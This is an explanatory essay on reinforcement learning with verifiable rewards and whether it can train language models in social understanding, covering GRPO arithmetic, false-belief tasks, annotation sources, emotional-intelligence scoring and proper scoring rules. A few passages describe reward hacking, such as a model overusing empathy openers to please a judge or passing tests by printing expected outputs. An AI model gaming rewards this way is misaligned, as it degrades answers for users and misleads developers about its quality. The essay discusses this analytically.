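# Verifiable rewards for social understanding in the training of language models

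## Verifiable rewards and the case for a social one

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by using a program to score each response against a rule, a test or a recorded fact. According to the RLHF Book, an online textbook on the later stages of language-model training, the term comes from the work on Tülu 3, an open model, in autumn 2024. The method has helped most in mathematics and programming, where an answer key or test cases can show whether a response is right. In 2025 and 2026 researchers also tried it on social understanding, rewarding a model for being right about what people believe, feel, say or do. Some questions about people, like maths problems, seem to have answers that do not depend on anyone's taste.

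### One training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. In reinforcement learning the model goes by the name of policy, meaning a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. Developers first train it to continue ordinary text, and usually then to imitate examples of good answers. Both stages give it something to copy. Reinforcement learning does not: the policy writes its own response, the response earns a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that well-rewarded responses become more probable. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, trace a large family of such algorithms back to a single objective, the expected reward:

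$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\theta(\tau)}[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\tau$ for a prompt with its response, $p_\theta(\tau)$ for the probability of that response under the current policy, and $R(\tau)$ for its reward. There are too many possible responses to sum over, so the algorithm estimates the direction of improvement from a sample.

The raw reward makes a poor guide, because a response that earns 1 on a prompt where everything earns 1 is nothing special. What matters is how much better a response did than the policy usually does on that prompt, a quantity known as the advantage. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network of about the policy's size to estimate what is usual. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, drops the second network. It samples a group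 of responses to one prompt and compares each with the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a model samples eight responses to a competition problem whose stored answer is 12. Three end in 12 and earn a reward of 1, and the other five earn 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, or 0.484. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. These figures use Shen and colleagues' formula, which divides by the group size when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less than the group size gives +1.21 and −0.72, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the things that affect the estimate.

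The update then raises the probability of every token in the three correct responses and lowers that of every token in the five wrong ones. Since all tokens in a response share one advantage, a correct answer is reinforced equally whether its reasoning is good or bad. Two mechanisms keep the update small. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. With a limit of 20%, for example, there is no incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.10 to above 0.12. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of itself.

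If all eight responses are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The formula is then undefined, and standard implementations set the advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains. The computation used to generate the eight responses is wasted, because their rewards contribute nothing to the policy's training. This is common. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts in about two groups out of three. *DAPO* (2025) filters such prompts out and keeps sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups, while *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) drops the group mean and assigns a flat +1 or −1. *EmoGavel* (2026) addresses the problem in a social setting, an emotion task where the model is rewarded for matching a stored two-way preference label. When every sampled response misses the label,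 the method adds the correct label to the group as one more response, so that the group includes a correct answer to reinforce.

Nearly uniform groups, by contrast, can produce large advantages. If one response in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65, about double that of each correct response when three are correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the same textbook issued as a paper, lists this as a bias of GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the policy gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

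### Where the score comes from

GRPO can use a numerical reward from any source. A rule-based verifier is a program that compares the final answer with a stored one or runs submitted code against test cases. A reward model is a neural network trained on rated examples to predict the rating of a new response. It is usually trained on pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one, on the assumption that the probability of preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is $\sigma(R(a) - R(b))$, where $R$ is the model's score and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function. A response that scores 1 point higher than another thus has a 73% chance of being preferred. An LLM judge is a language model that is given the response and instructions for scoring it, and it needs no special training.

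The Chinese company DeepSeek used all three to build its reasoning model R1, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics and code, it used a verifier. For helpfulness, it had another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, judge each pair of responses four times, with the order shuffled at random. It kept the pairs in which one response won by a clear margin and trained a reward model on 66,000 of them. The reward model therefore predicts DeepSeek-V3's judgments, which are themselves a stand-in for users' opinions.

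A gap between the reward and what its designers wanted to measure invites reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without improving on the intended quality, or while making it worse. Suppose a judge scores replies for empathy and favours those that open by naming the user's feelings. Training makes that opening more frequent, until the model uses it even with someone who only asked for a train time, which raises the score but makes the replies worse. Verifiers can also be exploited (a program can pass a fixed set of tests by printing the expected outputs), but they leave fewer opportunities. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for its reasoning tasks, after observing that policies exploit them during large-scale training.

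### The false-belief task

In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to reason from them. The classic test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in the early 1980s. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The experimenter then asks where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back.

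The answer is the basket. Someone who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is without keeping track of what Sally saw. The story deliberately makes Sally's belief differ from the facts, because otherwise a child or a language model could answer correctly with no idea of what she believes. Such stories can also test beliefs about beliefs. If Sally watched the move through a window and Anne did not notice, Sally will look in the box, but Anne will expect her to look in the basket.

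The task is interesting for RLVR because the answer follows from the story. A short program could record where each character last saw the marble and use that record to produce both the question and its answer. It could then check a response by matching a single word.

### The argument for social rewards

The case for training on such material has four premises:

1. Language models improve most where a program can check the answer.
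2. Social understanding matters for assistants, and it lags behind formal reasoning.
3. A program can check some social facts.
4. Training on those facts would generalise to social understanding at large.

If all four hold, rewarding a model for getting checkable social facts right should improve its understanding of people. If there are no such facts, a verifier has nothing to check. If the training does not generalise, the model will become very good at false-belief questions like the Sally-Anne test without understanding people better.

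The best-known evidence that checkable rewards are effective is DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero, an early version of R1. DeepSeek started from a pretrained model, skipped the imitation stage, and rewarded the model only for correct answers and correct formatting. At each step, DeepSeek sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Over the run, the model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

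Whether models improve *most* under verifiable rewards is harder to say, and the intermediate versions of R1 give mixed evidence. A stage of training aimed at reasoning raised AIME from 59.0% to 74.0%, while ArenaHard, a benchmark on which a language model compares chat answers, fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The final stage added scores from reward models, and AIME rose only from 78.1% to 79.8% while ArenaHard rose from 75.6 to 92.3. Taken at face value, these results mean that models improve at whatever earns reward, whether or not it can be checked. However, DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's own prompt format to collect the judgements behind its helpfulness reward model, so some of the ArenaHard gain may only be better agreement with that style of judging. DeepSeek also limited preference rewards to the last 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, and warns that using them for longer may lead to reward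 hacking. It seems safe to make the narrower claim that training with a verifier can run for thousands of steps and still produce gains in correct answers.

Training with a social verifier would also require a policy that already gets the answer right at least some of the time, a condition the premise leaves out. DeepSeek notes that its pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, so the base model could already produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to find and strengthen. The RLHF Book similarly describes post-training in general as mostly extracting ability that the base model already has.

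The claim that social understanding matters for assistants rests more on argument than on measurement. A reply can be factually correct and still wrong for the person who reads it. Developers do act on this idea. When DeepSeek designed R1's thinking style for everyday requests, it aimed to have the model begin with the user's situation, including unstated needs.

*ZenGen* (2026), published in July, provides a current measurement of the lag. It introduces SoMBench, a benchmark of social intelligence with 3,481 questions on 284 scenarios, covering subjects such as false beliefs, bargaining, deception and conflicting social norms. The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72.08%, and the weakest scored 42.69%. The average score was 41.2% on one of the hardest tasks, spotting that a person's beliefs are inconsistent.

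Several things weaken this evidence. Just over half of the questions (1,777) are rewritten variants, which the team selected partly because models got them wrong, so scores are lower by design. The headline figure measures the gap between models and the answer key, which may differ from the gap between models and people. SoMBench also has no mathematics, so any comparison with formal reasoning must use scores from different tests. On ToMBench, an older theory-of-mind benchmark, the best models already score 90% or more on about half of the reported dimensions.

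The breakdown by question format needs even more care, because it conflicts with the overall scores. *ZenGen* reports that models averaged 94.47% on single-choice questions and 55.60% on questions that ask for every correct option, with judgement and open-ended questions in between. Weighted by the number of questions, the four averages come to about 69%, which cannot be the average of 20 models if only three scored above 65% overall. Single-choice questions are probably the easiest, but the size of the gap is uncertain. SoMBench is decent evidence that current models still make many mistakes about people when the questions are designed to expose them, and weaker evidence that their social understanding lags behind their mathematics.

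Sally's basket shows that some social facts are checkable, but not how many. SoMBench's construction gives a rough idea of how hard it is to write questions about them. Two reviewers with a background in psychology answered each question without seeing the key, then inspected the answer. They passed 3,034 of 3,484 candidates, about 87%; the team revised nearly all the rest and threw out three. So people can write social questions with determinate answers, but roughly one draft in eight needs repair, and a training set without such a review would reward some wrong answers. Other labels, like the preferences in *EmoGavel*, record somebody's judgment and do not follow from a story. In training, the ZenGen team used stored answers for tasks that had them and an LLM judge for the others.

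Even with a correct answer key, the reward is noisier for social questions than for mathematics, because social questions are often multiple choice. A policy that guesses among four options will get at least one answer right in 90% of groups of eight responses, and GRPO will reinforce whatever reasoning came before the lucky guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing gets one right in fewer than 1% of groups.

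Generalisation has the weakest support. The RLHF Book says that reinforcement learning from human feedback carries over to new domains far better than imitation does, because it teaches what a better response looks like rather than one exact text. But DeepSeek reports that training R1-Zero on checkable reasoning left it with limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering. The ZenGen team reports gains over its base models on five social benchmarks, but it combined imitation, distillation from a stronger model and both kinds of reward. Some of its training questions also followed the formats of existing benchmarks, so one cannot tell what the checkable rewards contributed.

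SoMBench's results give some reason for doubt. On six abilities that SoMBench shares with older public benchmarks, the same three models missed 19% to 29% of the older questions and 38% to 56% of SoMBench's. Selection for difficulty explains part of that gap, perhaps most of it. But Claude Opus 4.8, which leads overall, scored lower than GPT-5.4 on reasoning from beliefs and desires to actions (47.8% against 52.2%). Social understanding may be a collection of loosely connected skills, in which case rewarding one could have little effect on the others. Evidence for the premise would have to come from out-of-distribution tests, in which a model trained on one kind of social fact is tested on another kind in an unfamiliar format.

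## What makes a judgment about people correct

A program can grade the false-belief task because the story makes clear what Sally saw. Everyday remarks are harder to grade. Suppose two coworkers, Ruth and Owen, have argued for twenty minutes about how to lay out a report, and Ruth says, "Fine, do it your way." A language model reads the exchange and must decide whether Ruth now agrees with Owen, still disagrees and is annoyed, or doesn't much care. To reward the right choice, a developer needs a stored answer, which could come from at least five sources. Those sources may give different answers.

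### Five sources of truth

If Ruth is a character in a story, the writer can decide what she feels. A label for her feelings is then correct because the writer chose it, as with Sally's belief, provided the text gives readers enough information to work it out. Some stories don't. ToMi, an older dataset, generates Sally-Anne stories from templates. *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023) criticises it for not clearly defining what each character can perceive and for including several ambiguous stories.

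Scripted games record more. *SocialReasonBench* (2026) takes 532 questions from video of narrative games. Of its labels, 56.4% could be checked against the game's interface, its flowchart of branching events, or both, and the other 43.6% were derived from the script and its branches. Many of the derived labels concern intentions, emotions and likely behaviour, which, like Ruth's annoyance, a game seldom stores as a variable. A writer can also be wrong about people. If a writer makes Ruth perfectly content, the label is correct for the story, but a model trained on many such stories learns how that writer thinks people behave.

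A developer could instead show the exchange to a panel of annotators and store the majority answer, which measures how the remark strikes outsiders. If Ruth says "fine" in that tone about everything and nobody on the panel knows it, they may all choose "annoyed" and all be wrong. A language model can also replace the panel. For *OmniToM* (2026), a benchmark of beliefs in short stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced all 156,401 labels. The researchers picked it by comparing several models with human annotations on a smaller sample. On that sample, it reached 94.42% accuracy in one stage of the labeling, but in the other its F1 score, which falls when a model misses items or adds wrong ones, was only 72.88. A program could check answers against these labels without calling a judge, but only because the model already made the judgments when it produced the labels.

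Or the developer could ask Ruth. She has access to her own mind that nobody else has, but she may not have noticed her annoyance, or may deny it because Owen is her boss. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how far outsiders' labels differ from such reports in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* They had 123 social media users submit 729 of their own posts and mark the emotions in each from a list of 27, plus "neutral". Six other people and five language models then labelled every post. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Averaged over the emotions, annotators who shared the writer's age group, gender and race found 29% of the labels the writer had chosen, and the language models found 50%. The writers' labels are also imperfect. The instructions asked which emotions the post expressed, and a post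 could be up to a year old, so each label is partly the writer's later reading of the text.

A fourth possibility is to wait and see what Ruth does. If she raises the same objection at Thursday's meeting, a recording can prove that she objected, but not what she felt on Tuesday, since she might have been persuaded by then and later changed her mind again. Feelings and conduct also differ in experiments. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) had 968 people offer support to a language model that described realistic troubles. Participants reported feeling empathy but systematically failed to express it. A grader would therefore call many of them unempathic if it relied on their messages, but not if it relied on their own reports.

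Annotators can also use recordings to correct their judgments. For *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025), two annotators traced the speakers' beliefs, goals and commitments through six dialogues (1,142 utterances), first without video of the events and then with it. The researchers graded both language models and the annotators' first attempt against the second version. The video shows what happened, but the annotators still had to infer what each speaker believed.

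Finally, a language model can play Ruth and report her thoughts. *ToMATO* (2025) builds four-option questions from conversations between role-playing models and uses the thoughts they verbalize as the correct answers. In some training methods, the simulator also gives a numerical score for the person's feelings after each reply. Either way, the grade measures agreement with the simulator's portrayal of someone like Ruth. If the simulator plays every "fine" as resentment, the policy will learn to interpret every "fine" that way.

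### Four meanings of "verifiable"

When a model answers 12 to a problem whose answer is 12, the reward has four properties that are easy to mistake for one:

1. The score is repeatable: the same response earns the same score every time.
2. A program computes it without a judge.
3. The policy cannot influence the standard: nothing it writes changes which answer is correct.
4. The score tracks the fact that the question is about.

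With Ruth, these come apart.

| Source of truth | Repeatable? | No judge? | Beyond the policy's influence? | What the score tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author or program | Yes | Yes, with fixed options | Yes | What the story stipulates |
| Annotators | Once stored; a new panel may differ | Only after people have judged the key | Yes | How outsiders read the remark |
| Ruth's own report | Once stored | Only if she picks from fixed options | Yes, if she has already reported | What she can and will say about herself |
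| Later behaviour | Once recorded | For simple acts, yes | Not if the policy talks to her first | What she did |
| Simulated Ruth | Only if stored | No, the simulator is itself a model making a judgment | Not if the policy talks to it first | The simulator's idea of her |

The first three properties do not guarantee the fourth. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Social IQa, a popular dataset of questions about everyday social situations. The question is how Ash will feel after retaking a failed test and redeeming themselves. Five people rated each option separately for plausibility on a scale of 1 to 5. "Proud" averaged 4.8, "relieved" 4.2 and "accomplished" 3.6, but "proud" is not the stored answer. A policy that chose it would earn 0 on every attempt, with no judge involved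 and no way to change the key, and GRPO would make the answer that people found most plausible less likely.

Ash is not a rare case. In 28 of the 125 Social IQa questions that Palta and colleagues sampled (22.4%), the stored answer did not have the highest plausibility rating. But when they showed people all the options together and asked for the best, the majority's choice matched the stored answer more than 87% of the time. So the "human answer" depends partly on how researchers ask for it, and 22.4% probably overestimates the share of outright errors in the answer key.

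Agreement between judges doesn't guarantee that they are correct either. The five language models in Li and colleagues' experiment generally agreed with one another more than the human annotators did, but still failed to match half of the authors' labels. Even a correct answer key can reward the wrong skill if the dataset has shortcuts. *DeSIQ* (2023) found that a small model could pick the right answers in another dataset, Social-IQ, without seeing the question or its context.

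### Consensus, expert and target scoring

Psychologists faced the same problem when they tried to measure emotional intelligence as an ability, using questions with right and wrong answers. A typical item shows a face and asks how much happiness it expresses. *Emotional Intelligence as a Standard Intelligence* (Mayer, Salovey and colleagues, 2001) describes three ways to score such items. Consensus scoring gives credit for agreeing with the public. If 56% of a large sample see a moderate amount of happiness in the face, a test-taker who gives the same answer earns 0.56. Expert scoring compares the answer with those of specialists. Target scoring compares it with what the person in the picture reported feeling. For Ruth, these methods would mean polling office workers, consulting emotion researchers, or asking her.

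The dispute began when Richard Roberts, Moshe Zeidner and Gerald Matthews gave Mayer and colleagues' first full test to a sample of their own. In the original study, the test's parts had ranked the people who took it very consistently, with an overall reliability of 0.96. But when Roberts and colleagues scored the same answers by the public's key and by the experts' key, the two general scores correlated at only 0.26. If each score correlates with people's true ability at $r$ or higher, the two scores must correlate with each other at $2r^2 - 1$ or higher, which is 0.28 when $r$ is 0.80. At least one of the scores therefore correlated with true ability at less than 0.80. Roberts and colleagues concluded that the questions might have no objective answers, and that the test might measure conformity.

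Mayer and colleagues replied that their experts had been two of the test's authors, and that individual experts are unreliable. They also traced part of the discrepancy to a statistical transformation, without which the overall correlation was 0.48. For a new test, they asked 21 members of a society of emotion researchers to supply the expert key. When they scored more than 2,000 people by this key and by the public's, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.98.

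This answers the complaint that the two keys diverge but, as Mayer and colleagues acknowledge, doesn't show that either is true. They also argue that emotional meanings belong to the human group, so experts become experts partly by studying what most people think. That seems right for conventions. In an office, "fine, do it your way" usually means roughly what most office workers take it to mean. But it also makes the 0.98 less impressive, because experts who learn from the consensus will share its mistakes. Mayer and colleagues give bullies as an example of a possible mistake. Most people would say that a boy who beats up another is unhappy with himself, while research from the 1990s suggested that bullies tend to think well of themselves.

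Roberts and colleagues objected that consensus scoring favours conformity, since it gives no credit for originality, and a writer who finds an original way to express an emotion ought to count as emotionally intelligent. Mayer and colleagues answered that the writer still has to know how readers normally react, much as a composer rarely shows creativity by playing off key. They added that ordinary intelligence tests also rely on judgment to score vocabulary and comprehension answers. These are reasonable defences of a test for people, but a training reward depends more on the scoring key, because the policy will move towards the most common reading wherever that is rewarded, including in cases where Ruth is unusual.

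There is also more than one way to compute a consensus. MacCann, Roberts and colleagues, in *Consensus scoring and empirical option weighting of performance-based Emotional Intelligence (EI) tests*, scored two parts of the newer test by five different rules. If 56% of readers think Ruth is annoyed, 30% think she is indifferent and 14% think she agrees, the three answers score 0.56, 0.30 and 0.14 under one rule, and 1, 0 and 0 under another.

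### Empathic accuracy

William Ickes and colleagues developed a form of target scoring for thoughts that change from moment to moment. In a typical version, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Empathy*, researchers film two people interacting in a natural setting, such as a waiting room. Immediately afterwards, each person watches the tape, reports their own thoughts and feelings, and guesses the other person's. Independent raters then score how closely each guess matches the other person's report, a measure psychologists call empathic accuracy.

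*It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) used a version with many observers. The researchers filmed interviews with nine men who had grown up in the Middle East. Each man watched his recording, paused it whenever he remembered having a thought or feeling, and typed what it was. The researchers cut the recordings at those moments and showed clips from four interviews to each of 326 White American students, who typed their best guess at what the man had thought or felt. At least three raters scored every guess from 0 (different content) to 3 (captured the gist with nothing wrong). The average score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.09.

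That is low even for this method, as Hodges and Kezer point out, and the students were guessing about strangers from another culture. People's thoughts also stray from what they say. While one man was saying that he didn't like to describe himself, he was thinking about a recent idea of his, "don't follow yourself", which no observer could have inferred from the clip. Zaki et al. (2008) found a similar limit in ratings of emotion, where observers' self-reported empathy predicted their accuracy only if the person they were watching was expressive. A reward of this kind would therefore depend heavily on whose thoughts the policy had to guess, and many of the zeros would give the policy no useful information.

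People can also score well without reading the individual. Students whose guesses followed stereotypes of Middle Eastern men were more accurate, contrary to Hodges and Kezer's prediction, perhaps because the stereotypes they had collected were less negative than they expected. Guesses that stayed close to what the man was saying were also more accurate, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they mostly see text. In earlier experiments that Hodges and Kezer review, people with only a transcript did better than people with only silent video, but worse than people who could hear the speaker.

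This method comes closest, of those psychologists have used, to testing whether an observer knows what someone was thinking. But it relies on raters to decide whether two descriptions of a thought match, and their reliability in this study ranged from 0.64 to 0.79. A fixed list of options would remove the need for raters, but it would also tell the observer which thoughts to consider.

### Literal and functional theory of mind

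Even a perfect guess about Ruth leaves open what to say to her next. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, call the ability to predict others' behaviour literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt to them functional theory of mind. They measure the literal kind by the distance between what the other party does, $a$, and what the model predicts, $\hat a$, over $T$ steps:

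$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

Here $D$ is any measure of distance, and $\phi$ allows the comparison to concern actions themselves or something behind them, such as intentions or feelings. The functional measure is regret, the reward that the model forgoes by not playing the best response to this particular partner:

$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^* - r_t)$$

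where $r_t$ is the reward the model receives at step $t$ and $r_t^*$ is what the best response would have earned.

In people the two usually go together. To test whether they do in language models, Riemer and colleagues had several models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against a partner who makes the same move every time. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, the best response is paper, which earns 1 per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its regret, the shortfall from the best response, is 1 per round.

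| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 played almost as badly as chance even though it predicted its partner's moves almost perfectly. Telling a model its partner's actual next move did not fully solve the problem, since Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.238 per round, nearly three times that of the simple program. The distilled DeepSeek model, which inherits its reasoning style from a model trained with verifiable rewards, played better than its own predictions would have allowed, but not consistently. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a partner who copied its moves, it predicted correctly 88.9% of the time but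 scored 4.789 points per round less than the best response would have, compared with 0.248 for the simple program.

These are old models and very simple games, and current models may well play them better. But the results show that a high score on one measure doesn't guarantee a high score on the other, so the choice of which to reward matters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026), a survey, still treats this "knowing-doing gap" as a deeper criticism of theory-of-mind tests than leaked test data. A reward for choosing "annoyed" trains literal theory of mind. That may be enough for a system that only advises a person who then decides what to do, a view that Riemer and colleagues discuss. An assistant that has to answer Ruth needs functional theory of mind, and to reward that, the developer needs a definition of a good outcome as well as a fact about her. Rock, paper, scissors has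 set payoffs, but for Ruth the developer must decide whether a good outcome means that the report gets finished or that she feels heard.

### Questions without a single answer

The most serious objection to social rewards is that social questions often have no correct answer. Wu, Lei and colleagues (2026), who themselves train models on such questions, call social reasoning "inherently polysemic and context-dependent" in *Social-R1*, meaning that the same evidence supports several readings. *ZenGen* makes a similar point about roles and power. If Ruth tells Owen "do it your way", she may be delegating as his manager, or she may be his junior and see this as the safest way to end the argument.

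Some of this is just missing information. There may be a fact about what Ruth felt that a longer transcript would reveal. Culture is harder, because two communities can have the full story and still read it differently. Mayer and colleagues cite research finding that people everywhere recognise basic facial expressions, while societies teach different rules about when to show them. Mayer and colleagues left open whether the public's and the experts' answers would hold in non-Western societies. In Li and colleagues' experiment, annotators who shared the author's age group, gender and race found 29% of the author's labels, against 24% for annotators who differed on at least two of the three. The gap is statistically significant but small, and the authors were all in the United States, so we can infer little from it about differences between countries.

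Dataset builders have mostly not tried to find out. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (2025) reviewed the papers behind 30 benchmarks and found none that gave better social representation as a motive, though a second annotator thought Social IQa's did. Palta and colleagues' own raters were all in the United States. Majority scoring makes the problem worse. If a fifth of the panel comes from a community where Ruth's remark is simply polite, the stored answer will still be "annoyed", and a policy that reads her correctly by that community's standards will get no reward.

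The usual reply is that a useful subset of social questions has determinate answers, and that developers can find it. Palta and colleagues' results support this. They inspected a sample of the questions whose stored answer was also the most plausible one and found no prominent fault in the great majority. On questions of this type in Social IQa, people chose the stored answer 94.4% of the time. Careful writing still leaves some doubt. Wu and colleagues used three independent annotators to build 800 difficult questions, and report human accuracy as 87% in one place and 89% in another. So on roughly one question in eight or nine, the person was wrong, the stored answer was wrong, or the question had more than one good answer.

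The reply shows that usable training data exists. But filtering for agreement removes the cases where people misread each other, probably including Ruth's remark. Those are presumably among the cases where an assistant with better social understanding would be most useful.

A developer can sometimes keep a question that has no agreed answer by specifying in it what determines the answer. "How does Ruth feel?" may have no agreed answer, but "Which word did Ruth pick from this list an hour later?" and "What would most office workers in Ohio say she felt?" both do. Where opinion is divided, the model can instead predict how it is divided. The answers to the two rewritten questions may differ, and a model that learns to answer the second has learned about observers in Ohio, which may or may not help it judge how Ruth feels.

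## Scoring predictions when people disagree

Suppose 100 people imagine themselves in Owen's place when Ruth says, "Fine, do it your way." Sixty say they would be annoyed by her tone, 30 would be indifferent, and 10 would be pleased to have won. A developer turns their answers into training data. In each example, the policy reads a description of the argument and predicts how one of the 100 would feel. It receives a reward of 1 if it gives that person's answer and 0 otherwise.

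If the policy answers "annoyed", "indifferent" and "pleased" with probabilities $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$, its expected reward is

$$0.6q_1 + 0.3q_2 + 0.1q_3$$

A policy that gave each answer as often as people do would earn an average of 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.46. One that always answered "annoyed" would earn 0.60, the maximum. Even if the policy starts at the human proportions, training makes "annoyed" more probable, because that answer earns more than the policy's average of 0.46 and the other two earn less. This continues until the policy almost never gives the other answers. If the developer stores only the majority answer, the result is the same, though the policy probably reaches it sooner.

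### Whether the minority is mistaken

Minority answers are not always careless errors, so losing them can do harm. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with a simpler judgment, whether one sentence follows from another. They had 50 raters judge each of about 500 sentence pairs on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Careless errors should scatter around a single centre, so the researchers fitted some of each pair's ratings with one bell curve and with a mixture of several, then checked which fit better predicted the remaining ratings. Most pairs had one centre, but about 20% had a substantial second cluster. For example, people split over whether swatting something has to be forceful.

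Raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings was 0.34 with only a pair of words, 0.41 with full sentences and 0.56 with a paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski acknowledge that fatigue from longer reading may explain some of the increase, but the evidence for separate clusters was also stronger with sentences than with single words. A longer transcript of Ruth and Owen's argument might likewise increase disagreement among readers.

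Training on questions with a single right answer may also make models worse at predicting such splits. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the share of annotators who would apply a label, such as hate speech or positive emotion, to a text. It compared DeepSeek's R1 models with ordinary chat models built on the same bases. On items where at least a third of annotators had disagreed with the majority, the R1 models came closer to the human split in only 9 of 50 matched comparisons. The reasoning sampled from the R1 models mostly relied on the assumption that every annotator would apply the guidelines in the same way.

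The average errors reflect less badly on the R1 models. With no examples in the prompt, they missed the true share by about 25 percentage points, against 21 for chat models told to reason step by step and 26 for chat models that answered immediately. All three did worse than a program that always answered "50%", which would never have been off by more than 17 points because the researchers had picked items on which the minority made up between a third and a half. The models didn't know how the items had been picked, though. R1's verifiable rewards came mainly from mathematics and code, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a developer trains directly on social labels.

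### The logarithmic and Brier scores

A developer who wants to keep the minority answers can ask the policy for a probability for each one, then score those probabilities against what one person actually answered. Let $q_k$ be the probability that the policy states for answer $k$, and let $o_k$ be 1 for the answer the person gave and 0 for the others. Two common formulas are

$$\text{log score} = \ln q_{\text{given}} \qquad\qquad \text{Brier loss} = \sum_k (q_k - o_k)^2$$

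where $q_{\text{given}}$ is the probability stated for the answer the person gave. A higher log score is better, and so is a lower Brier loss. A training reward would use the log score as it stands and the Brier loss with a minus sign.

For the honest report (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the expected log score is 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1, or −0.90. The Brier loss is 0.26 if the person is annoyed, 0.86 if indifferent and 1.26 if pleased, so the expected loss is 0.54.

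| Report (annoyed, indifferent, pleased) | Expected log score | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | −0.90 | 0.54 |
| Overconfident: 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −1.85 | 0.78 |
| Know-nothing: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.67 |

The overconfident report does worse than the know-nothing report on both scores, even though its majority answer is correct. Under the 1-or-0 reward, a policy that sampled its answers from the overconfident report would have received an average reward of 0.59, close to the maximum.

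Both formulas are proper scoring rules, meaning that nobody can expect to improve their score by reporting something other than the true probabilities. For the Brier loss, the proof is short. If $p_k$ is the true probability of answer $k$, then $o_k$ is 1 with probability $p_k$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_k \left[p_k(1-q_k)^2 + (1-p_k)q_k^2\right] = \sum_k (q_k - p_k)^2 + \sum_k p_k(1-p_k)$$

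The policy cannot change the second sum. The first is never negative, and it is zero only when every $q_k$ equals $p_k$. The honest report is therefore better than any other.

The two scores differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier loss can't exceed 2, but the log score has no lower limit. If the person turns out to be pleased, a policy that gave "pleased" a probability of 0.001 gets a log score 2.3 points lower than one that gave it 0.01. *Judging with Confidence* (2025), which trains language-model judges to predict how human preferences divide, keeps the log score finite by clipping probabilities that are too close to 0 or 1.

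### The best attainable score

The second sum in the proof is irreducible uncertainty, the loss that remains even when the policy reports the true proportions. For Owen's question it is 0.24 + 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.54. For a question on which people split 95%, 4% and 1%, it is only about 0.10. A policy that wrongly reported (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) on that question would have an expected loss of 0.13, still far lower than the loss for a perfect report on Owen's. A low reward may therefore mean that the policy predicts people's answers poorly, or just that people disagree on the question. To tell which, a developer needs many people's answers to the same question. With one answer per question, a developer can still compare two policies on the same set of questions, but can't tell how close either is to the best attainable score.

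How much of the loss is irreducible depends on the information in the prompt. If the prompt added that this person had already lost three arguments to Ruth that week, people who fit the description might split less evenly, and the best attainable loss would then fall.

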